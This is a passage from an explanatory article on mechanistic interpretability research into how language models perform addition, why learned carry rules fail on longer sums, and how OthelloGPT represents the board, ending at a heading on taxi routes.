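Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a language model has to produce the full sum, such as 14, not just a remainder. Researchers have repeatedly found that language models represent numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. These periods suit decimal numbers, but they give much of the same information.

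Take 6 + 8 = 14. It leaves remainder 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. But every number ending in 4 is even and leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5, so the three remainders together fix only the last digit. Ten numbers below 100 fit equally well: 4, 14, 24 and so on up to 94. (Periods of 7, 9 and 10, which have no common factors, would separate 630 numbers.)

A circle of period 100 helps. Suppose each circle gives every candidate a score of $\cos(2\pi(c-14)/T)$, where $T$ is its period, and the model adds the scores:

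| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 16 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2.00 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, so that circle alone barely separates 14 from 15. The small circles separate those two easily but can't separate 14 from 24, and 14 leads 24 by only 0.19 on the large circle. Even with all four circles, 14 and 114 tie. To break that tie, the model needs a signal of the number's size that doesn't repeat within the range of numbers it handles.

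*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found this division of labour in GPT-2-XL, an early language model, after training it on sums of numbers up to 260. The trained model got 99.7% of new sums right. Filtering out particular periods inside the network produced the mistakes you would expect from the table. Removing the long periods from the MLP layers cut accuracy to 36%, and the wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Removing the short periods from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6.

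The circles came from ordinary language training. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on sums from scratch, it developed no circles and its answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch got 54% of sums right. It got 100% when they gave it the number embeddings (the vectors a model starts from for each token) of an already trained model and kept them fixed.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at models whose internals they couldn't examine. All of GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, which they take as a hint that it uses circles too. This is weak evidence, because forgetting a carry in schoolbook addition also makes the answer wrong by 10 or 100.

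### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models add numbers from 0 to 99 without any extra training on sums. Two of them, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were among the models in which Nikankin and colleagues had found heuristics. The third was Llama3.1-8B.

They propose that a model represents a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\Big]^{T}$$

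with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine quantities in the model's running state. With a single circle the shape would be a helix, like a spring that turns as it climbs. The climb is the plain $a$ at the start of the list, and it provides the missing signal of size.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the helix for the right one. If the helix contains the information the model needs, this should raise the logit of the right answer about as much as swapping in the right number's whole internal state. For comparison, they also swapped in a statistical summary of the same size that assumes no particular shape.

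| Task | Whole state | Helix | Summary with no assumed shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of $a \div 2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix works well for addition and subtraction. For division, multiplication and the equation, it recovers less than the summary that assumes no shape, so these models must represent something about numbers that the helix misses. The result for the equation is surprising, because its answer is just $a$.

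Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J computes a sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a + b$, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. At some layers, the nine-number helix for the sum captured more of the information the model used than a 27-number summary did.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock, but they could not find its defining step, the multiplication of cosines and sines. The evidence for the inputs and outputs is much stronger than the evidence for the computation between them, and the heuristics account has a gap at nearly the same point. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

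### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 = 95. It found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. A feature on the last-digit path responds when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

Schoolbook addition carries a 1 from 6 + 9 to the tens column, but the model may not need to because it has two paths. If the rough path places the sum between 90 and 100, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. If Llama3-8B also works out the size of the answer separately, that might explain why no carry reached the tens column when Baeumel and colleagues swapped its units column.

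Schoolbook addition is a general procedure that uses a memorized table of single-digit sums. The 6-and-9 feature looks like a heuristic because it resembles an entry in such a table, but it could also be part of a general procedure.

The tracing method used in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, can give a result that differs from what the original network does, because it trains a more readable component to imitate the MLP layers and traces the computation through that component instead. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, tried the method on GPT-2 Small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using a task in which the model has to name a year later than a given one. The method found sensible features, but some promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, whereas an earlier study of the actual neurons had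 found a clear dependence on that year.

### How Llama finds the month six months after August

Asking which month comes six months after August is a better test than asking for a sum, because a model could answer without doing ordinary addition. Language models represent the months as points on a circle, so Llama-3.1-8B could start at August and go halfway round. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows that it instead turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February.

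The model's mistakes suggest that it adds numbers rather than moving around a circle of months. On a circle, crossing from December to January is a step like any other, so it shouldn't make a question harder. But Llama-3.1-8B answered every question correctly when the month's number plus the number of months added was at most 12, 68% when the total was between 12 and 24, and 31% when it was higher.

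To find where the addition happens, the researchers looked for small sets of directions in the running state, at most 16 out of 4,096, that each carry one part of the problem. Just before the neurons of layer 18, at the last position, they could swap the starting month alone or the number of months alone, and the answer changed as expected more than 93% of the time. Just after those neurons, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, but they could swap the answer itself. They found the same change at layer 18 for weekdays and hours.

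Researchers tested whether the result of one task could be used in another. They ran the model on "6 + 8 =" and copied its activations, along the directions that held the sum, into a question about months. The model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. They also did the reverse, copying the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model produced 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, the expected sum appeared in more than 60% of cases. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they came out as different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced them to a month.

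Even for month questions that the model got wrong, 63% of the interventions revealed the correct sum. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, the model may correctly compute 10 + 20 = 30 but fail to convert 30 into June. The addition seems to be more general than the conversion, which works worse as the sum grows. How the conversion works is still unknown.

The 114 is the tie shown in the table. The circles with periods up to 100 give 14 and 114 the same position, and the researchers suggest that the model never needs a hundreds digit for calculations with months.

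### The 28 neurons

The core of the addition is the set of 28 neurons in layer 18 mentioned in the previous section. Setting them all to zero lowers accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. On questions that span up to one full cycle, accuracy falls from 81% to 37% for months, from 92% to 41% for weekdays and from 93% to 51% for hours.

Each neuron fires in a regular pattern with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. None has a period of 7, 12 or 24, the periods you'd expect if the model cycled through the days of the week, the months of the year or the hours of the day. Each neuron adds an arrow to a circle shared by neurons with the same period, and together the arrows point to the answer's remainder when divided by that period. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows for periods 5 and 10 both point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by either number.

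The researchers hypothesize that these neurons also supply the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. A Llama neuron multiplies two readings of the running state. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mostly on the starting hour and the other mostly on the number of hours to add, which is the kind of product the Clock requires. In plain addition, both readings respond to both numbers, so the product is harder to interpret.

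The researchers also trained probes to read the circles during plain addition, then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers about months. Moving the circles to the positions for 6 made the model favour June, whatever the question was. This is good evidence that the tasks share the circles, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. The intervention also worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plainer account of the same work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

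The weekday results are even messier. When the researchers copied a weekday result into a sum, the number they got was 4 higher than it would be if Monday counted as 1. They are confident that the model uses the addition neurons for weekdays, but they don't claim to understand how it numbers the days.

### Heuristics or parts of an algorithm?

Two of the 28 neurons respond to whether the numbers are odd or even. One fires when both are even, the other when one is even and one is odd. Nikankin and colleagues would call these neurons remainder heuristics, while *Arithmetic in the Wild* treats them as the period-2 circle. Switching both off moves probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as both accounts predict.

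Other heuristics fit the circles just as well. A rule that fires whenever the result has a 5 in the tens place repeats every 100 numbers, so it corresponds to one slice of a period-100 circle. Removing the neurons for that slice would mainly hurt the model's accuracy on sums whose results fall in it, so the ablations by Nikankin and colleagues are also consistent with a network that adds using circles.

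However, some of their rules don't fit, such as those for remainders modulo 7, 11 or 13, which don't correspond naturally to circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Their clearest example, the neuron for multiples of 13, belongs to multiplication, where the helix also works poorly. These models may add by a fairly tidy procedure but multiply by a much less tidy one.

The month experiments are the best evidence that something in the model puts the steps in order. A bag of heuristics could go straight from "August" and "six" to "February". It would not explain why the model computes 14 first, or why it can reach the right total and then give the wrong month. Within the addition step, however, the model adds up contributions from many neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern. Both descriptions can be right, because the neurons' combined contributions produce the answer and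 the circles explain why that answer is correct.

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours, so its procedure counts as an algorithm if the word means reusing the same machinery. But a model can also reuse a bag of heuristics, since Naganna and colleagues found that symbols, code and word problems share heuristic neurons.

If "general" means that a short description covers all the cases, the circles fit that definition better than a list of 3,200 labelled neurons. Nine quantities describe how GPT-J represents a number, and one formula describes what should happen to them. But this short description loses some accuracy. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values from their formula, the model kept only about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

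### Where the circles run out

The strictest test of a general addition procedure is whether it works on numbers larger than those in training. None of these experiments shows that it does, and most of them can't test it. Zhong and colleagues' networks add modulo 59, so they can be right on all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs but have no way to represent the number 60. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers that fit into one token, which end at 361 in GPT-J, 557 in Pythia-6.9B and 999 in Llama3.1-8B. In GPT-J, the direction that tracks a number's size also jumps sharply at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

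A limit like this doesn't mean that the procedure is a collection of special cases. An eight-digit pocket calculator adds by a general rule, but it can't show the answer to 99,999,999 + 1 because the answer has nine digits. Unlike the pupil who never saw a carry, it gets every sum right as long as the answer fits on its display.

The calculator applies the same rule in every column, so it needs only one more column to handle a ninth digit. But circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all return to their starting points after 100, so adding more neurons with those periods would never separate 14 from 114. To do that, the model has to learn a longer circle or a more precise signal of size from examples. On a circle with a period of 1,000, neighbouring numbers are only about a third of a degree apart.

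A fixed set of circles can therefore add every pair of numbers within its range correctly without being a general algorithm, meaning one that works on numbers of any size. Llama3.1-8B receives numbers above 999 in several pieces. To add them, it must carry from one piece to the next, and the circles for a single piece don't provide a way to do that.

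## Why rules that work on short sums fail on longer ones

Language models write a number from left to right, but carries move from right to left. To write the first digit of 147 + 255 = 402, a model must already have accounted for two carries. The units column overflows and carries a 1, which raises the tens column's sum from 9 to 10 and sends another 1 to the hundreds column. With 252 in place of 255, nothing carries and the answer is 399, so the first digit can depend on the last column.

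Researchers call it a cascading carry when a carry into one column causes that column to send a carry to the left. This happens only when the column's two digits add up to 9, because a sum of 10 or more always sends a carry and a sum of 8 or less never does. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9. With random digits, 90% of the time it is therefore enough to look one column to the right to tell whether a column receives a carry, and looking two columns to the right is enough 99% of the time.

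### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look exactly one column ahead and guess when that isn't enough. For a problem with $k$ numbers, the rule takes the largest carry a column can receive to be $m = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$. If the digits in the next column to the right add up to $t$, there are two candidates for the carry that comes out of it:

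$$\text{low} = \lfloor t/10 \rfloor, \qquad \text{high} = \lfloor (t+m)/10 \rfloor$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down. The candidates are the carries that would result if the neighbouring column received the smallest or the largest possible carry. If both candidates are the same, the rule uses that carry, and otherwise it picks one of them at random.

For two numbers, $m$ is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, and both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1. The hundreds digit is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the correct answer, 440. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. Since 9/10 rounds down to 0 but 10/10 is 1, the rule gives 3 or 4 as the hundreds digit with equal probability.

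Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two older open models that write one digit at a time. They trained linear probes to predict the answer's digits from the running state at the moment the model writes the hundreds digit. The probes recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time at every layer, compared with 10% for guessing, and did notably better on the tens digit. This evidence is only suggestive, because a probe can miss information stored in a form it can't read.

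The better test used five sets of 100 sums, and each set had a different carry pattern. The last two columns show how often each model got the hundreds digit right.

| Carry pattern | Example | Is one column enough? | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| Tens column overflows by itself | 252 + 163 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
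| Tens digits add up to 9, units overflow | 246 + 155 | No | 77% | 81% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, units don't overflow | 256 + 142 | No | 71% | 86% |

The models fail where the rule predicts, but they do better than chance. A model with no information about the units column would average 50% across the bottom two rows, because favouring one guess would help in one row and hurt equally in the other. Mistral averages 74% and Gemma almost 84%, so both must get some information from two columns away.

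### Checking the predicted accuracy

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit of a three-digit sum right 97.4% of the time. Two digits have 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. The rule gives the right digit for 18 of them and is right half the time for the other, so its expected accuracy is (18 + 0.5)/19 = 0.974. Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%, or 98.0% and 97.5% with a worked example in the prompt. The researchers call this an almost exact match with the prediction.

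However, the 19 sums aren't equally likely. Only one pair of digits adds up to 0, while ten pairs add up to 9. With random digits, the rule has to guess one time in ten, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. This correction is not in the paper. Three of the four measured scores are above 95%, as you'd expect if the models guess correctly more than half the time. Using the accuracies from the table in place of 50% gives about 97.4% for Mistral and 98.4% for Gemma, so Mistral's 94.6% probably includes some other kind of mistake. The close match with the published prediction is partly luck, and the five carry patterns are much better evidence for the rule.

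The same correction applies to longer lists of numbers. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so the rule has to guess whenever the neighbouring column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. That covers nine of the 37 possible sums, and treating all 37 as equally likely gives the paper's predicted accuracy of 87.8%. But the last digit of a sum of random digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the rule has to guess 30% of the time and gets 85% right. With a worked example, Gemma got 90.7% of these first digits right and Mistral 81.4%, so the results don't favour either prediction. Without a worked example, they got only about 40% of the full four-number answers right.

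Llama-3-8B passed all five tests almost perfectly because it writes a three-digit answer as a single token. It writes six-digit answers as two tokens, and the problem returned at the boundary between them. The model handled carries into the first token that started in the neighbouring hundreds column. But when the carry started one column further away, in the tens, as in 111,382 + 111,634, accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply.

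But writing order can't explain every mistake in a column. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had the same model add four to eight numbers whose total fit in one token. About 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. They attribute this to the model representing each digit of a number on a separate circle.

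### Two ways a small flaw grows

What happens to the lookahead rule on longer sums? An $n$-digit sum has $n$ carries, counting the one that may create an extra digit at the front. The carry out of the units column is certain, because nothing enters that column. Each of the others comes out right with probability 0.95, so

$$P(\text{all digits right}) \approx 0.95^{\,n-1}$$

The chance of getting the whole sum right is 90% for three digits and 38% for 20 digits. As with the pupil who never saw a carry, the rule is no less accurate on any single column of a longer sum, but there are more columns where it can make a mistake.

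*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-32B got 26% of 35-digit sums right with its written reasoning switched off. That is between the 17% that coin tosses would give and the 42% that guesses right three times in four would give. Many other kinds of error could produce the same figure, so it doesn't show that Qwen3-32B uses the rule.

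A flaw can also go unnoticed at the training size because the inputs that expose it are rare. Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, and it reached about 99% accuracy. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, explain that the model could move a carry at most two columns. It therefore failed on 77778 + 22222 = 100000, where the carry has to cross four columns whose digits each sum to 9.

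A rule that fails when a carry has to cross two or more columns that add up to 9 would rarely fail on short sums. A column overflows by itself with probability 0.45, and the next two both add up to 9 with probability 0.01. Five-digit sums have three places where this can happen, so about 1.35% of them need such a carry. That fits the network's accuracy of about 99%. The network can't take longer numbers, but a rule with the same flaw would fail on 36% of 100-digit sums and 99% of 1,000-digit sums. Sorting has a similar problem, since longer lists are more likely to contain two nearly equal values.

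The table compares these flaws on random sums. Its figures are calculations from the digit probabilities, not measurements.

| Digits in each number | Coin toss when the next column adds up to 9 | Right three times in four in that case | Fails only when a carry crosses two or more 9s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 38% | 62% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

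Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer can remove random slips, but a model that can't move a carry across enough columns will give the same wrong answer each time. It needs a different procedure, and training examples that reward learning one.

Quirke and colleagues found that two-layer networks trained on data with extra cascading carries label each column in one of three ways. The column sends a carry, doesn't send one, or adds up to 9, in which case it sends a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. The network combines these labels before it outputs any digit of the answer. For 44444 + 55556, the units column sends a carry and the other four columns each add up to 9, so the carry reaches the front and the first digit is 1.

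The first such network, for five-digit sums, got at most one answer in a million wrong. Seven more, for numbers of five, six or ten digits, were equally accurate and used the same procedure. So writing the answer from left to right does not by itself prevent accurate addition. The researchers added both a layer and the rare examples, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. However, they report that no smaller network they tried was accurate enough.

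Ordinary language models can also hold an exact procedure for addition. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote new weights directly into two small Qwen models instead of training them. The agent could run the models only on sums of up to 12 digits, yet in all ten official sessions the resulting model correctly answered every test sum of up to 30 digits. After fine-tuning on the same practice material, the larger model lost accuracy as the numbers got longer, so training on these examples hadn't produced a working procedure even though the model could hold one.

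### Knowing every column and still failing

A network can fail on longer sums even after seeing every case that can arise in a single column. Each column involves two digits and either a carry or no carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and all of them occur in two-digit sums. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 two-digit sums and tested them on three-digit ones. The models failed for several reasons, each of which became visible only after he had dealt with the one before.

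The network failed even when only the layout of the sums changed. It got 92% of sums right in the layout 49 + 07 = 056, but only 0.08% when each number in the same sums had an extra leading zero, as in 049 + 007 = 0056. Including the longer layout in training raised accuracy on it to 44% but lowered accuracy on the original layout to 59%. The network still got almost no real three-digit sums right.

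One reason was that the network had learned to use the hundreds digit of the answer to show whether there was a carry. The largest sum of two two-digit numbers is 99 + 99 = 198, so that digit was always 0 or 1 during training. Adding targeted examples reversed this preference, while adding the same amount of other data did not. Even with the targeted examples, accuracy rose only to between 2.5% and 4.5%, because the network now often got the leading digits right and the remaining ones wrong.

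Examples that taught the network to combine the two parts brought accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries, compared with 31% to 42% for a control. Most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit. In a slightly larger network, one more repair raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

These networks are tiny and each repair adds suitable examples, so the later stages are weak evidence of what a network could learn from two-digit sums alone. The layout result, which is harder to dismiss, shows that a network can fit all 200 column cases in one place without learning a rule it can apply in another. Testing on randomly held-out two-digit sums would not detect this, because the remaining sums still cover every case.

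### Predictable mistakes on Collatz sequences

Errors on hard instances can come from a procedure that stops too early, even when they look like random guesses. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found this with the Collatz sequence, which replaces an even number $n$ with $n/2$ and an odd number with $(3n+1)/2$.

They trained small transformers to jump several steps at once. Starting from an odd number, the network has to apply the odd rule $k$ times, until the result is even, and then halve it $k'$ times, until it is odd again:

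$$\kappa(n) = \frac{(3/2)^k\,(n+1) - 1}{2^{k'}}$$

The sequence goes from 7 to 11, 17 and 26, and then to 13. So $k = 3$, $k' = 1$ and the right output is 13. The arithmetic is simple once you know the two loop lengths, but these depend on how the number ends in binary. For example, $k$ is the number of 1s at the end, which is 3 for 7 because 7 is 111 in binary.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, each using a different base from 2 to 57 to write numbers. Each network saw about 300 million examples, with starting numbers up to a trillion. The best reached 99.7% accuracy and the worst 25%, but all of them learned the same groups of numbers in the same order. The numbers in a group shared a binary ending, and a network got either more than 95% or less than 1% of a group right. For example, the base-11 network had learned the numbers whose binary form ends in 001 or 1011. These make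 up 37.5% of odd numbers, and the network's overall accuracy was 37%.

In more than 90% of the failures, the network did the right calculation with the wrong loop lengths. It typically used the longest loops it had learned so far. Accuracy alone would show that the network failed on 63% of problems, but not that it had learned the arithmetic and only got the number of repetitions wrong.

Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks learned deep properties of the problem instead of shortcuts. That is fair about the arithmetic, but the networks handled the loops one length at a time. Half of all odd numbers have $k = 1$, a quarter have $k = 2$, and an eighth have $k = 3$, so each longer loop is rarer in the training data. A general algorithm would keep going until the number became even, whereas these networks are closer to the adder that can move a carry only two columns.

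### Unfamiliar digits

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025), Yan, Lu and colleagues rewrote sums in new symbols, which kept their structure but removed the familiar digits. According to the summary in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), models that were good at ordinary addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols, and models sometimes broke the rule that A + B equals B + A.

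The failure with symbols is good evidence that what the models learned is tied to ordinary digits. It is weaker evidence that they have no addition procedure, because a model might fail to translate the symbols before it starts adding. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar problem with months, often finding the right total and then naming the wrong month. The failure with swapped numbers is stronger evidence that the models have no addition procedure, since swapping numbers requires no translation.

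### How current models do on long sums

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) became a standard reference for the limits of transformers on problems with many steps. Two years later, Charton and Narayanan still cited it for the observation that many models failed at multiplication unless one of the numbers was small. The strongest models no longer fail in this way. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten language models without tools on October 31, 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each got all 120 multiplications right, with numbers of up to 20 digits.

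Addition was harder only because the numbers were much longer. The table shows how many of 20 sums some of the models got right at each length, with reasoning set to high:

| Model | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
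| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they don't have to guess carries they haven't worked out yet. If errors were independent, 19 right answers out of 20 at 1,000 digits would mean about one mistake in 20,000 columns. With only 20 sums per length, small differences between models mean little.

Some of the failures have nothing to do with carrying. Gemini 4 Argon reached its limit of 32,768 tokens in 9 of its 13 errors, and most of the open models also ran out of tokens in most of their errors. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 instead gave complete but wrong answers, which had 1 to 637 incorrect digits and the same form as correct answers.

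Mohsenvand doesn't sort these errors by cause, but Bie, Dick and colleagues did so for slightly older models in *AI-rithmetic* (2026). They gave each model 10,000 sums with numbers of 1 to 100 digits and looked for two kinds of mistake. The first is a carry mistake next to a column that totals 9 or 10, where one unit decides whether there is a carry. The lookahead rule makes only this kind of mistake. The second is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. Together these explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% by GPT-5. Most of Claude's errors were carry mistakes, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers.

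Misalignment depends partly on how a model splits up numbers. GPT-5 splits digits into groups of three, starting from the left. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end, so its accuracy could go up when the numbers got longer.

Bie and colleagues tested whether carry mistakes multiply in the simple way described above. They selected sums with exactly 15 of these borderline columns and counted how many of those columns a model got right before its first carry mistake. For several models, the counts were close to what independent errors would produce, although some models were more reliable at the last borderline column.

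Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy declined more steeply, staying nearly perfect on short sums and then falling faster than it would with a constant error rate. Accuracy fell to 50% at 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude Sonnet 4, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok 4. The two findings are compatible if errors are roughly independent within a sum but the error rate per column rises with the length of the sum. In that case, a formula such as $0.95^{n-1}$, fitted to short sums, would overestimate accuracy on long ones.

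A model may also change its method as the numbers get longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula for how accuracy falls with length. The formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek on ordinary addition but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. When the prompt made Gemini Pro follow one fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted it too. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro may otherwise choose different procedures for different lengths. If so, its results on short sums would be a poor guide to the procedure it uses on long ones.

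Mohsenvand proved, with a computer-checked proof, that when a model's steps can also read its earlier steps, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length, however long the problems in it. For any such set, he can construct a model that passes every test but makes a mistake on a longer problem.

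## Narrow rules in board games, street maps and planetary orbits

The general procedure for addition is a short list of steps. For many other tasks, the general solution is an internal model of the situation, which researchers call a world model. It might represent where the discs are on a board, how a city's streets connect, or what pulls on a planet. A network can work out the next step from a world model, but it might also get the next step right by using many local regularities, as the heuristic neurons seem to do in arithmetic.

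### A board the network never saw

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, along a row, column or diagonal. The trapped discs change colour. A player who can't trap anything misses the turn.

OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights. Its makers trained it to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which rechecks several well-known probing results, reports that the model predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions.

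Probes can read the board from the network's internal state. The first successful probes were small neural networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that such a probe might be computing the board instead of finding it. Linear probes are too simple to do that, but at first they got more than 20% of squares wrong. A linear probe gets 99% of squares right when it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by color.

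Some of that accuracy requires no information about flips, because a disc that never flips keeps the colour of whoever played it. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares the probe with an imaginary board on which no disc flips. The probe closes 92% of the gap between that board and the real one, so the running state contains the results of the flips. The network also uses this information. When researchers changed a disc on the internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the changed board.

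### One rule among many

A readable board doesn't tell us how the network computes it. In 2024, a group of researchers examined the individual neurons, and their best guess was that the network uses a bag of independent heuristics. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one of the rules the group found. It involves four squares in a line, A4 to D4, and belongs to a neuron in the network's second layer:

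*If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.*

Suppose Black plays A4 when White has discs on B4 and C4 and Black has one on D4. The two white discs turn black. White moves next, so B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent, and the rule is right. But if B4 was already black, C4 was white, and Black's move was legal because of some other line, C4 stays white and the rule wrongly marks it as the opponent's. This happens because the neuron checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied, not by whom. Later layers usually correct the mistake.

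The rule also applies only to this part of the board. A person who understood flipping would apply the same idea to every line, but the network uses different neurons elsewhere on the board.

A person following a game of Othello would update the board after every move, up to 60 times. OthelloGPT can't do this, because it has only eight layers. By the time an upper layer has worked out the board after move 29, the lower layers have already processed move 30 without that information. A collection of rules that are probably right, followed by corrections, may be close to the best that a network of this shape can do.

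### How much the rules explain

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, but accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

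They then chose one pattern of discs that makes a move legal and switched off the neurons whose trees responded to it. For moves outside the central 4 × 4 block, the probability fell by 6.2 percentage points when that pattern made the move legal, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern did. It fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where the chosen pattern made the move legal and in 8% of the others.

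So the rules matter where they should, but in about two thirds of the positions the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability without them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they are missing other mechanisms. Some neurons may follow rules too long for a tree of four questions to capture. Another study found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which don't fit the description of a local rule. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds that the representations of different squares and colours share structure, so the model's final representation of the board is probably more orderly than the process that produces it.

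Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. You'd expect this if the network used many slightly unreliable rules, because late positions depend on more earlier flips, but Cao and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

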